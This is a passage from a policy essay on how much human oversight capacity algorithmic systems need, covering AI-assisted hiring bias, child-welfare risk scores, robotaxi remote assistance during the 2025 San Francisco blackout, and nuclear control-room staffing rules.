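The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

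Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told everyone in the generic group that relying on the model's advice might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

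The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this override rate of around 45% as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is good, though in an audit it would look like vigorous oversight. The professionals tended to override the fair AI in favour of applicants they already preferred, and to follow the generic AI more when it shared their preferences.

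The pay scheme makes the result somewhat harder to interpret. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, so some may have followed discriminatory advice to earn more. But real recruiters also have targets. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

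In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These measures are sensible because adding more recruiters with the same preferences and incentives would probably not have reduced the discrimination found in the experiment.

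### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did noticeably better. They answer a hotline for suspected abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

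The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff had seen scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Like a planted-error test, the fault in effect tested whether staff would catch wrong scores, though it did so by accident. It affected real cases, and the staff didn't know about it.

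Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to child-welfare services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

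These results are encouraging, though a nine-point gap for the mistaken labels is modest. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. Staff were therefore recovering information the tool had lost, which is easier than improving on a model that is working properly.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could catch the tool's errors first because they could still look up a family's history in the county's data system, which held the correct information even when the tool had counted it as zero, and had time to do so. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores, and the researchers think an explanation might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged staff from checking the records.

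The other cases lacked some of these conditions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw only facts that the generic AI also had, so they had no independent way to check its advice. Polish counsellors could learn more from the person in front of them, but they had only a few minutes. Discouraging overrides can't fully explain Poland's low rate, because Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to close mandatory cases and still closed about a third of them.

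The study examined past decisions, so it couldn't test which condition mattered most. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they would never have practised without it. If they do worse, an office's oversight capacity could fall as experienced staff leave, even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

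Most policies on government algorithms don't address any of these conditions. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight, including laws and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that many public-sector tools already have a person making the final decision, and that an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

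Fourteen documents emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with the software, but officials often use this discretion badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently override a tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, but none offers a test for whether a particular arrangement is good enough. Understanding the software also helps less than one might expect. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

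Green concludes that people mostly cannot perform the role these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable by implying that someone will catch the errors. The policies also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

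In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly relied on judges' discretion, letting them consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own judgment. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score serves a purpose only if it changes some sentences, in which case its use needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

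The conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is a little too sweeping. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with laypeople, and Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, although the conditions in that study were unusually good. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes a newer experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It seems reasonable to assume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

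Green would put that burden on the agency before it adopts a tool. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was, and Green argues that police facial recognition should be one of them. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the software could do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

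An agency that planned to combine people and software would also have to test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, then with the practitioners who would use the tool, followed by monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its justification and need approval from the public or an elected body before starting. This kind of approval has precedents. Since 2018, for example, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology.

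Such a process might well have stopped the Polish scheme. The ministry would have had to publish the scoring formula, which it refused to disclose until a court ruled against it in 2016, and show that counsellors could recognise a wrong profile.

But Green's proposal is mainly about whether to adopt a tool, and it sets no limit on caseload. An agency could run its experiments with rested staff and 20 minutes a case, win approval, and then give each counsellor 234 clients. A capacity condition would hold the agency to the caseload it had tested.

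Green also warns that better oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders can point to the quality of the checks. A capacity condition can't solve this problem. Even if a police force had enough well-trained reviewers to catch nearly every false facial recognition match, people could still reasonably object to constant surveillance. Lawmakers would have to settle that objection through the risk tier or a ban before assessing oversight capacity.

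## Robotaxis: how many vehicles a remote worker may support

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxi companies still employ people in distant offices to help when a car's software can't determine what to do. These workers look at a car only when it requests help, so one person can support many cars, whereas Polish job counsellors had to handle every case. China's transport ministry has limited how many cars each worker may support. American companies choose the number themselves, and the largest of them could not keep up with its cars' requests during a power cut in December 2025.

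### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff drive vehicles or only assist them. Most said their staff only assist. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks, and a truck follows their suggestions only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional described a typical case in which a car stops at a congested pick-up point and sends an agent its proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage, and the car checks the road again before it moves.

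Tesla lets its staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo, the largest American operator, has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

Remote driving requires more workers per car than remote assistance. A remote driver can handle only one car at a time and must see the road with almost no delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant can advise one car in seconds and move on to the next, so the number of assistants a company needs depends on how often its cars request help and how long each response takes. A network delay of a quarter of a second matters much less for advice than for driving. The wait for a free assistant matters more, because the car may be stopped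 in a traffic lane until one responds.

### China's ratio of one to three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis. The city government must first approve remote supervision, and the taxis must stay within designated areas. Less capable taxis need a safety officer on board.

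This is close to a capacity condition. The car's level of automation determines whether the officer may leave the vehicle, and the number of officers limits the size of the fleet, so a company with 60 officers on duty may run 180 cars. But the guidelines don't set a response time or detection rate. They call for officers to be trained, including after software updates, and to be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. Having to take control makes the job partly remote driving, which helps explain why the ratio is so strict.

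The ratio still appears to be in force, but only as part of a trial. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre that translated the guidelines, had seen no final version by October 2025. China's industry ministry has since issued mandatory safety standards that take effect on 1 July 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). They cover Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which can do without one under set conditions. The automated system must be at least as safe as a qualified human driver. If regulators can enforce that requirement, the case for a fixed ratio may weaken.

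How cities apply the ratio is less clear. The guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements. Beijing's 2024 draft rules required a driver or safety officer on board, or the ability to intervene remotely (The Star, *Beijing legislates for robotaxis as backlash against them climbs*, 2024). Shenzhen revised its rules in May 2026 to open the city to Level 4 taxis (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). Shanghai's draft taxi law, reproduced in *上海拟依法推动自动驾驶技术在出租汽车行业的应用* (董, 2026), supports automated taxis and requires taxi companies to have safety managers in keeping with the scale of their business. This requirement is looser than the ratio and applies to managers rather than remote officers.

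It is also unclear which cars the ratio covers. The guidelines require an officer on board "highly automated" taxis, a category that corresponds to Level 4, and most of today's commercial robotaxis are Level 4. Cities that let them run without one seem to rely on their own pilot schemes, so the national ratio may be more of a reference point than a limit applied in practice.

Applying the one-to-three ratio strictly would be expensive. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had 1,159 robotaxis in early 2026, according to Wang (2026). If all of them were on the road at once, the company would need 387 officers on duty. Covering a full day in eight-hour shifts would take 1,161 shifts, or about one per car, compared with three for an ordinary taxi that runs day and night. The ratio therefore caps a company's savings in driving labour at two thirds, however good its cars become.

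On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled at the same time in Wuhan. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026) attributes this to a cloud system failure and reports that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April. More remote officers would not have helped, because an officer who has lost the connection to a car can't do anything for it, even with only three cars to look after.

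### Waymo's 70 assistants

US law sets no ratio of remote workers to vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. China's ratio of one person to three cars would require 1,000 people for the same fleet.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because Waymo's assistants don't drive and some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any moment. But some of the 70 assistants belong to a team that deals with crashes and the police, which leaves fewer people for ordinary requests.

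Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help, but its staffing sets an upper limit on the help they can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars completed about 400,000 trips a week, so assistants could have spent at most 106 seconds on the average trip, or 53 seconds if they were busy half the time. This is much less labour than a human driver would provide, which supports Waymo's claim that the cars mostly drive themselves. But a company that staffs for the average has little spare capacity when many cars need help at once.

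The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) says that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At one assistant per 43 cars, 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty. If Waymo kept only the 70 it had on duty in February, each would support about 286 cars. The February staffing number seems to be the latest public one, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo is adding assistants as the fleet grows or giving each assistant more cars.

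### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that it was safe to go. These requests were manageable in smaller outages, but in this one the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests spiked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* acknowledges that a backlog formed and that late answers added to the congestion.

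This left passengers sitting in stopped cars. One passenger, an AI engineer, told Fortune (2025) about spending three minutes trying to reach customer support before giving up and getting out.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the city. If every long stop happened at a dark traffic signal, there was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings of such signals.

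The emergency phone line was overloaded too. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly's paper. But a city spokesperson quoted by Futurism said that the call lasted 53 minutes and that the dispatcher spent most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

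SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City first responders moved at least two of the cars. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

### A hypothetical backlog

Waymo has not released the figures needed to reconstruct its queue, so every number in this example is invented. A company has 300 cars in a city and 10 assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. On a normal day the cars send six requests a minute, and the assistants can keep up. In a blackout the cars send 15 a minute, and the backlog grows by five cars a minute.

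| Company's response | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| Five more assistants after 10 minutes | 15 | 15 | 50 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A third of the cars off the road after 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| Two thirds of the cars off the road after 10 minutes | 5 | 10 | None | None |
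| Software that asks a third as often from the start | 5 | 10 | None | None |

If the company did nothing, half the fleet would be stuck within half an hour. Even if the power then came back and requests fell to six a minute, the assistants would need another 38 minutes to clear the queue. Five extra assistants would only stop the queue from growing. The company would have to remove a large share of its cars before they get stuck, or use cars that need help less often.

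In a real queue, a waiting car meets no new signals, which slows the growth of the backlog, but it can trap the cars behind it, which may then request help too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had seen robotaxis block one another before and argues that a company may need to free particular cars first. An office that answers requests in order of arrival could spend minutes on a car that has no room to move. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

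### Waymo's fix and Koopman's criticism

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it was a much smaller company. After the blackout, it updated its software to give cars information about regional outages so they cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a new system for prioritising urgent problems. They declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

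Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had more cars needing help than it could handle, and Koopman thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The hypothetical example supports this, since it is easiest to remove cars before the queue gets long.

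The software update is a sensible response to blackouts and costs far less than keeping hundreds of assistants idle in case of one, but it covers an event that Waymo now understands. An earthquake could put rubble on the streets, cut phone networks and produce questions that no update covers, all in the same hour. Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he suggests mock disaster drills with city officials present. Such a drill would measure oversight capacity under the conditions in which it is most likely to fail, which normal operating data can't do.

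It would also help to know how often assistants stopped the car in response to the old confirmation requests, which Waymo's post doesn't report. If they almost always told the car to go, dropping most of the requests does no harm. If they stopped it one time in 50, the update removes a check that was preventing mistakes.

Smith questions whether a car that stops in a live lane to wait for advice is really Level 4, since a Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car that pauses in traffic as no human driver would is arguably Level 3, and wants the industry's definition of a safe stop to include a minimum standard. Where cars stop also affects staffing. If they could always pull over before asking for help, a slow answer would annoy the passenger but would not hold up an ambulance.

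### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey's letters went to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked each company 14 questions, including how often remote staff intervene, where they work and how long they take. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

Waymo argued that raw request counts would mislead because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. May Mobility said companies count such sessions differently, so the figures would not be comparable. Both points are fair, but they support a common definition rather than secrecy. A regulator could ask for the number of requests answered by a person per 1,000 miles and the number that left a car stopped in a traffic lane. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

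Motional came closest to giving a trend. About 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% did by 2026. The company presents this as evidence that its cars have improved, and they probably have, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions per car rose or fell. Suppose a car needed 100 interactions in some period in 2022, 90 of them involving such obstacles. If the number of other interactions stayed at 10, a fall in the obstacle share to 6% would mean about 11 interactions in total over a period of the same length. If the other interactions grew tenfold, the total would be about 106.

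The companies were more open about working conditions. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility's schedule looks better given the evidence that attention fades during long monitoring, although handling separate requests may be less tiring than watching continuously. Tesla audits a random sample of help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if it finds gaps in their knowledge. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and retrains all its assistants every six months. It also hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme's training and working practices in 2025. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention a test under heavy load.

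In its letter, Zoox commits to monitoring how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calling in more people, moving work to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis available. This is a voluntary capacity condition, but Zoox doesn't say at what workload it acts, and no outsider can check whether it does.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, most of them without a US driving licence. The evidence about accuracy is more serious. The companies said that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. One incident is not enough to establish how often assistants are wrong, but it shows that a quick answer can be worse than none and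 that the car does not always catch an assistant's mistake.

Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### California's rules of April 2026

California acted sooner. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, adopted regulations on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, companies with cars on public roads have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials next to a car must also be able to reach remote staff by voice link within 30 seconds. If officials close off an emergency zone electronically, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen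 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The 53-minute call would break the 30-second rule. But the rule covers calls from officials, not requests from the cars, and the December backlog began with those requests. A company could hire enough people to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds and still have too few assistants to get the cars moving.

Companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and must train and certify them. The assistants need a valid driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers face stricter rules, including having held a licence for three years. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but the rules set no such limit for smaller vehicles.

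Companies must also report "immobilizations", including how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The DMV previously had to get this information from the news and social media. However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it from there. A car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes until an assistant answers, and then drives on, does not count. Of the 1,593 long stops in December, about 63 (4%) ended in a manual retrieval, and the new reports might have covered few others.

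The DMV's enforcement powers have improved. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. When cars from the operator Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Now it can order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, or require a person in the vehicle. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. This lets the DMV match fleet size to the company's demonstrated ability to manage it, though the DMV is free to decide what evidence is enough.

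### A fixed ratio or a response time

California's 30-second response standard applies only to calls from emergency officials, but a regulator could extend it to requests from the cars. The standard would then be an alternative to China's ratio of vehicles to remote workers.

A ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the officers and the cars. It also limits delays when all the cars need help at once. If every car requests help at the same moment and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits two minutes with one officer per three cars and 42 minutes with one per 43. A company can't weaken this protection by changing how often its cars request help.

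But the ratio does not depend on how often the cars need help. An operator whose cars need help once a month must hire as many officers per car as one whose cars need it every hour, so improving the cars does not reduce the staff required. In the hypothetical city with 300 cars, the ratio would require 100 officers, who would spend 6% of their time answering requests on a normal day. Long idle periods are bad for attention, and the ratio does not ensure that the officers answer correctly.

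A response-time standard rewards companies for improving. A company can meet it by hiring more people, running fewer cars or building cars that need less help, and will presumably choose the cheapest option. Regulators would not have to guess how many staff are needed for a technology that changes every few months.

But the figures would need careful definition. Waymo told Markey that its average response takes "a matter of seconds". Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests in a week, answering 98,400 in 10 seconds each and the other 1,600, all on one afternoon, in 10 minutes each. Its average is 19 seconds. The company would fail a weekly rule that 99% of answers must come within 30 seconds, but if the rule applied to a month with 400,000 requests, it would pass because only 0.4% were late. To detect slow responses during a blackout, the standard has to apply to each hour, or at least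 to the worst hours.

The harder problem is that a company can meet the standard by making its cars request help less often. A car that requested help whenever it was less than 99% sure could be changed to do so only below 95%. Requests would fall and response times would improve, but the car would make more mistakes on its own. Waymo's update after the blackout also reduces requests. The update probably reflects better information about outages rather than less caution, but the response times would be the same in either case.

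Other data could distinguish the two. If cars request help less often because they drive better, collisions and traffic violations at dark signals should not rise. California collects crash reports from commercial robotaxis, and police can now report their traffic violations. But the state requires reports of hard braking only from vehicles with a testing permit, so the DMV would miss one of the earlier signs that a commercial fleet was taking too many risks.

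On balance, a response-time standard is the better main rule for an established operator, as long as it covers the cars' own requests in the busiest hours and the regulator also counts errors and blocked lanes. A ratio makes more sense for a new operator, which has no record to use in predicting its cars' requests. Under China's trial guidelines, however, an operator cannot earn a looser ratio through good results.

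## Nuclear plants and air traffic: activity limited by qualified staff

Like China's robotaxi fleets, American nuclear plants have a fixed minimum number of staff, but a company can get permission for a smaller crew if it proves in a simulator that the crew is enough. In air traffic control, the regulator can instead cut the number of flights when too few controllers are at work.

### The minimum crew for a reactor

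A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum number of licensed operators a nuclear plant must have on each shift. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two ordinary operators. If it runs two reactors from the same control room, it needs a third ordinary operator. A licensed person must also be at the controls of every fuelled reactor. These requirements are conditions of the operating licence, so a company without enough licensed operators can't lawfully run the plant.

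The table resulted from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says in its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) that a plant previously needed only one person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In interim criteria from 1980, the NRC explained that it wanted two senior operators because one had to stay in the control room and the shift supervisor had to be free to walk around the site.

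The table's staffing numbers suit control rooms that run one or two large reactors, and the NRC accepts that they could be too high or too low for other designs. Since 2005, NRC staff have judged exemption requests using the method in *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791; Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005). The applicant describes how the plant will run, analyses the operators' tasks and tests its proposed crew in the conditions that would challenge them most. The NRC then decides whether the public would be about as safe with that crew as with the one the table requires.

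### NuScale's request for three operators

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. Having one person at the controls of each would take 12 operators, but NuScale proposed six in 2015 and later reduced the number to three. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the expert panel that advises the NRC, calculates that a footnote to the table would imply a crew of six for three reactors in one room, which is twice the crew NuScale wanted for 12.

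NuScale Power began with a task analysis, a list of everything the operators would have to do, with the time and number of people each task needs. Its *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), published with the NRC's safety evaluation, shows how this worked for one job. After Three Mile Island, plants had to add a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew understand an accident. NuScale first gave this advisor 32 tasks, then deleted ten, mostly duplicates, and split others to make five new ones, which left 27. Seventeen of these were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait. NuScale gave all 27 to the rest of the crew and dropped the position.

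NuScale also ran simulator trials, because a list of tasks can't show whether three people could manage them when several things go wrong at once. In August 2016 two crews of six each worked through three difficult scenarios. They did well enough that in May 2019 the company tried two crews of three. It wrote new scenarios, because the old ones had circulated inside the company and the participants might have seen them.

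The participants had received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator for an earlier test, and they got another 34 hours of preparation. Only three of the 20 events in the new scenarios had come up in their practice sessions.

All three scenarios went beyond the accidents that the plant's safety systems are designed to handle. In one, a reactor leaked coolant and suffered core damage whatever the crew did, which NuScale intended to put the operators under stress. Another combined a serious accident at one reactor with trouble at a second. In the third, a fault affected every reactor and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. NuScale also included automation failures in the scenarios. NRC staff later watched recordings of each trial.

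| What NuScale measured | How | Result for the crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Checklist of the tasks in each scenario | All done, except one administrative task in one trial |
| Time | Limits for the urgent tasks | All within the limit, with time to spare |
| Workload | Operators' own ratings, from 0 to 100 | Averages of 13 to 21, depending on the position |
| Awareness of the plant's condition | Questionnaires at set points | 90% to 100%, with an average of 97% |

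A supervisor in the unwinnable scenario gave the highest single workload score, an 80 for frustration. The other two operators in that trial had fairly low scores.

### Why the NRC agreed

In May 2021 the NRC accepted a minimum crew of three for up to 12 reactors, at least two of them senior operators, with no technical advisor. The trials were part of the reason, but the plant's design probably mattered more. In the accidents the plant must be able to withstand, the reactors shut down and cool themselves, and the Advisory Committee notes that nobody would have to intervene for 72 hours. In rarer accidents only two human actions are important. One person can do either from the control room, and the crew would have about 90 minutes in the case with the least time to act that NuScale analysed.

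The approval applies only to plants where the displays still link alarms to the right procedures, the operators have the specified training, and the crew doesn't also serve as the fire brigade. The simulator had modelled 50-megawatt reactors, and NuScale was already planning to raise their output to 60 megawatts. NRC staff didn't know whether the change would create new work for the operators, so they relied on the approval's conditions, which required the company to evaluate the crew again if a more powerful reactor needed a third important human action.

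Any company that wants to build a NuScale plant and use the crew of three still has to apply for its own exemption, though it can use the approved staffing plan as the basis for its request.

### How much six trials can prove

Two crews and three scenarios make only six trials. Crews that failed 39% of the time in such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing six in a row. The true uncertainty is greater because the same six people took part throughout. The NRC could accept so few trials because the plant would be safe in most accidents even if the crew did nothing. A lender whose reviewers are the only protection against a wrong refusal has no such safety margin. It would need a planted-error test with a few hundred cases to estimate its detection rate reasonably well.

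The trials also tested operators at their busiest. If the average workload was 13 to 21 out of 100 in scenarios designed to be hard, a normal night shift must be very quiet, and attention fades during long, quiet monitoring. The Advisory Committee warned that operators might come to trust the computer interface too much. It recommended drills in which the interface fails completely and drills in which it fails partly and confusingly. It also wanted an independent engineer on the crew during the first start-up, until people had experience of running several reactors together.

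Another weakness is that all three operators were in the room when each scenario began, although the staffing plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that the third operator would have ample time to return, and the NRC agreed. That answer is reasonable for a plant that can go 72 hours without operator action, but it would be a poor one for a company whose AI agents send payments that nobody can recall ten minutes later. Such a company should test the people on duty when staffing is lowest, for example the two working at 3 a.m. rather than the five working at noon.

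No NuScale plant is running yet, so all the evidence for the crew of three still comes from simulators.

### Part 53: crews without a table

Since 29 April 2026, developers have also been able to license a reactor under Part 53, which Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes as optional. The older routes remain open, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), and the crew table still applies to plants that use them.

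Part 53 has no staffing table. If a plant's safety depends on its operators, the applicant proposes their number, positions and qualifications, and must support the proposal with an analysis of the work. The NRC must approve the staffing plan as part of the licence (eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026)). The company must then maintain the approved staffing until it permanently closes the plant and removes the fuel (eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026)). The process NuScale used to get an exception is now the normal procedure.

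A second class of plant, called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" in the rule, can have much lighter staffing. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), the plant must meet its safety limits in an accident without human action, and it must be designed so that no credible human mistake can disable its safety features. The company then needs enough operators to monitor the reactors continuously and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. Operators may work away from the control room, but they must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are.

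Even these plants must arrange access to someone with an engineering degree or licence, in case operators face a situation their procedures and training don't cover. This restores part of the job that NuScale removed, though the engineer doesn't have to be on site.

To qualify for the lighter class, an applicant has to show that nothing terrible follows if staff make a mistake or fail to act. A low rate of alarms isn't enough. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a limit on what it can reach. An agent that can only draft refunds for a person to send needs less supervision than one with access to the bank account, even if both make the same number of errors.

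The rules are still changing. In May 2026 the NRC proposed rules for very small reactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. In July it also proposed overhauling the older licensing routes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable" and hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

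### The flight cuts of November 2025

Nuclear regulators set the size of the crew before a plant opens, but in air traffic control the flights are already scheduled when staff fail to arrive.

During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, air traffic controllers had to work without pay, and a growing number stayed at home. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recorded more "staffing triggers", which are alerts that a facility doesn't have enough controllers to provide normal service. There were 2,740 delays in one weekend. On 6 November the FAA (2025) announced that it would cut flights by 10% at 40 busy airports.

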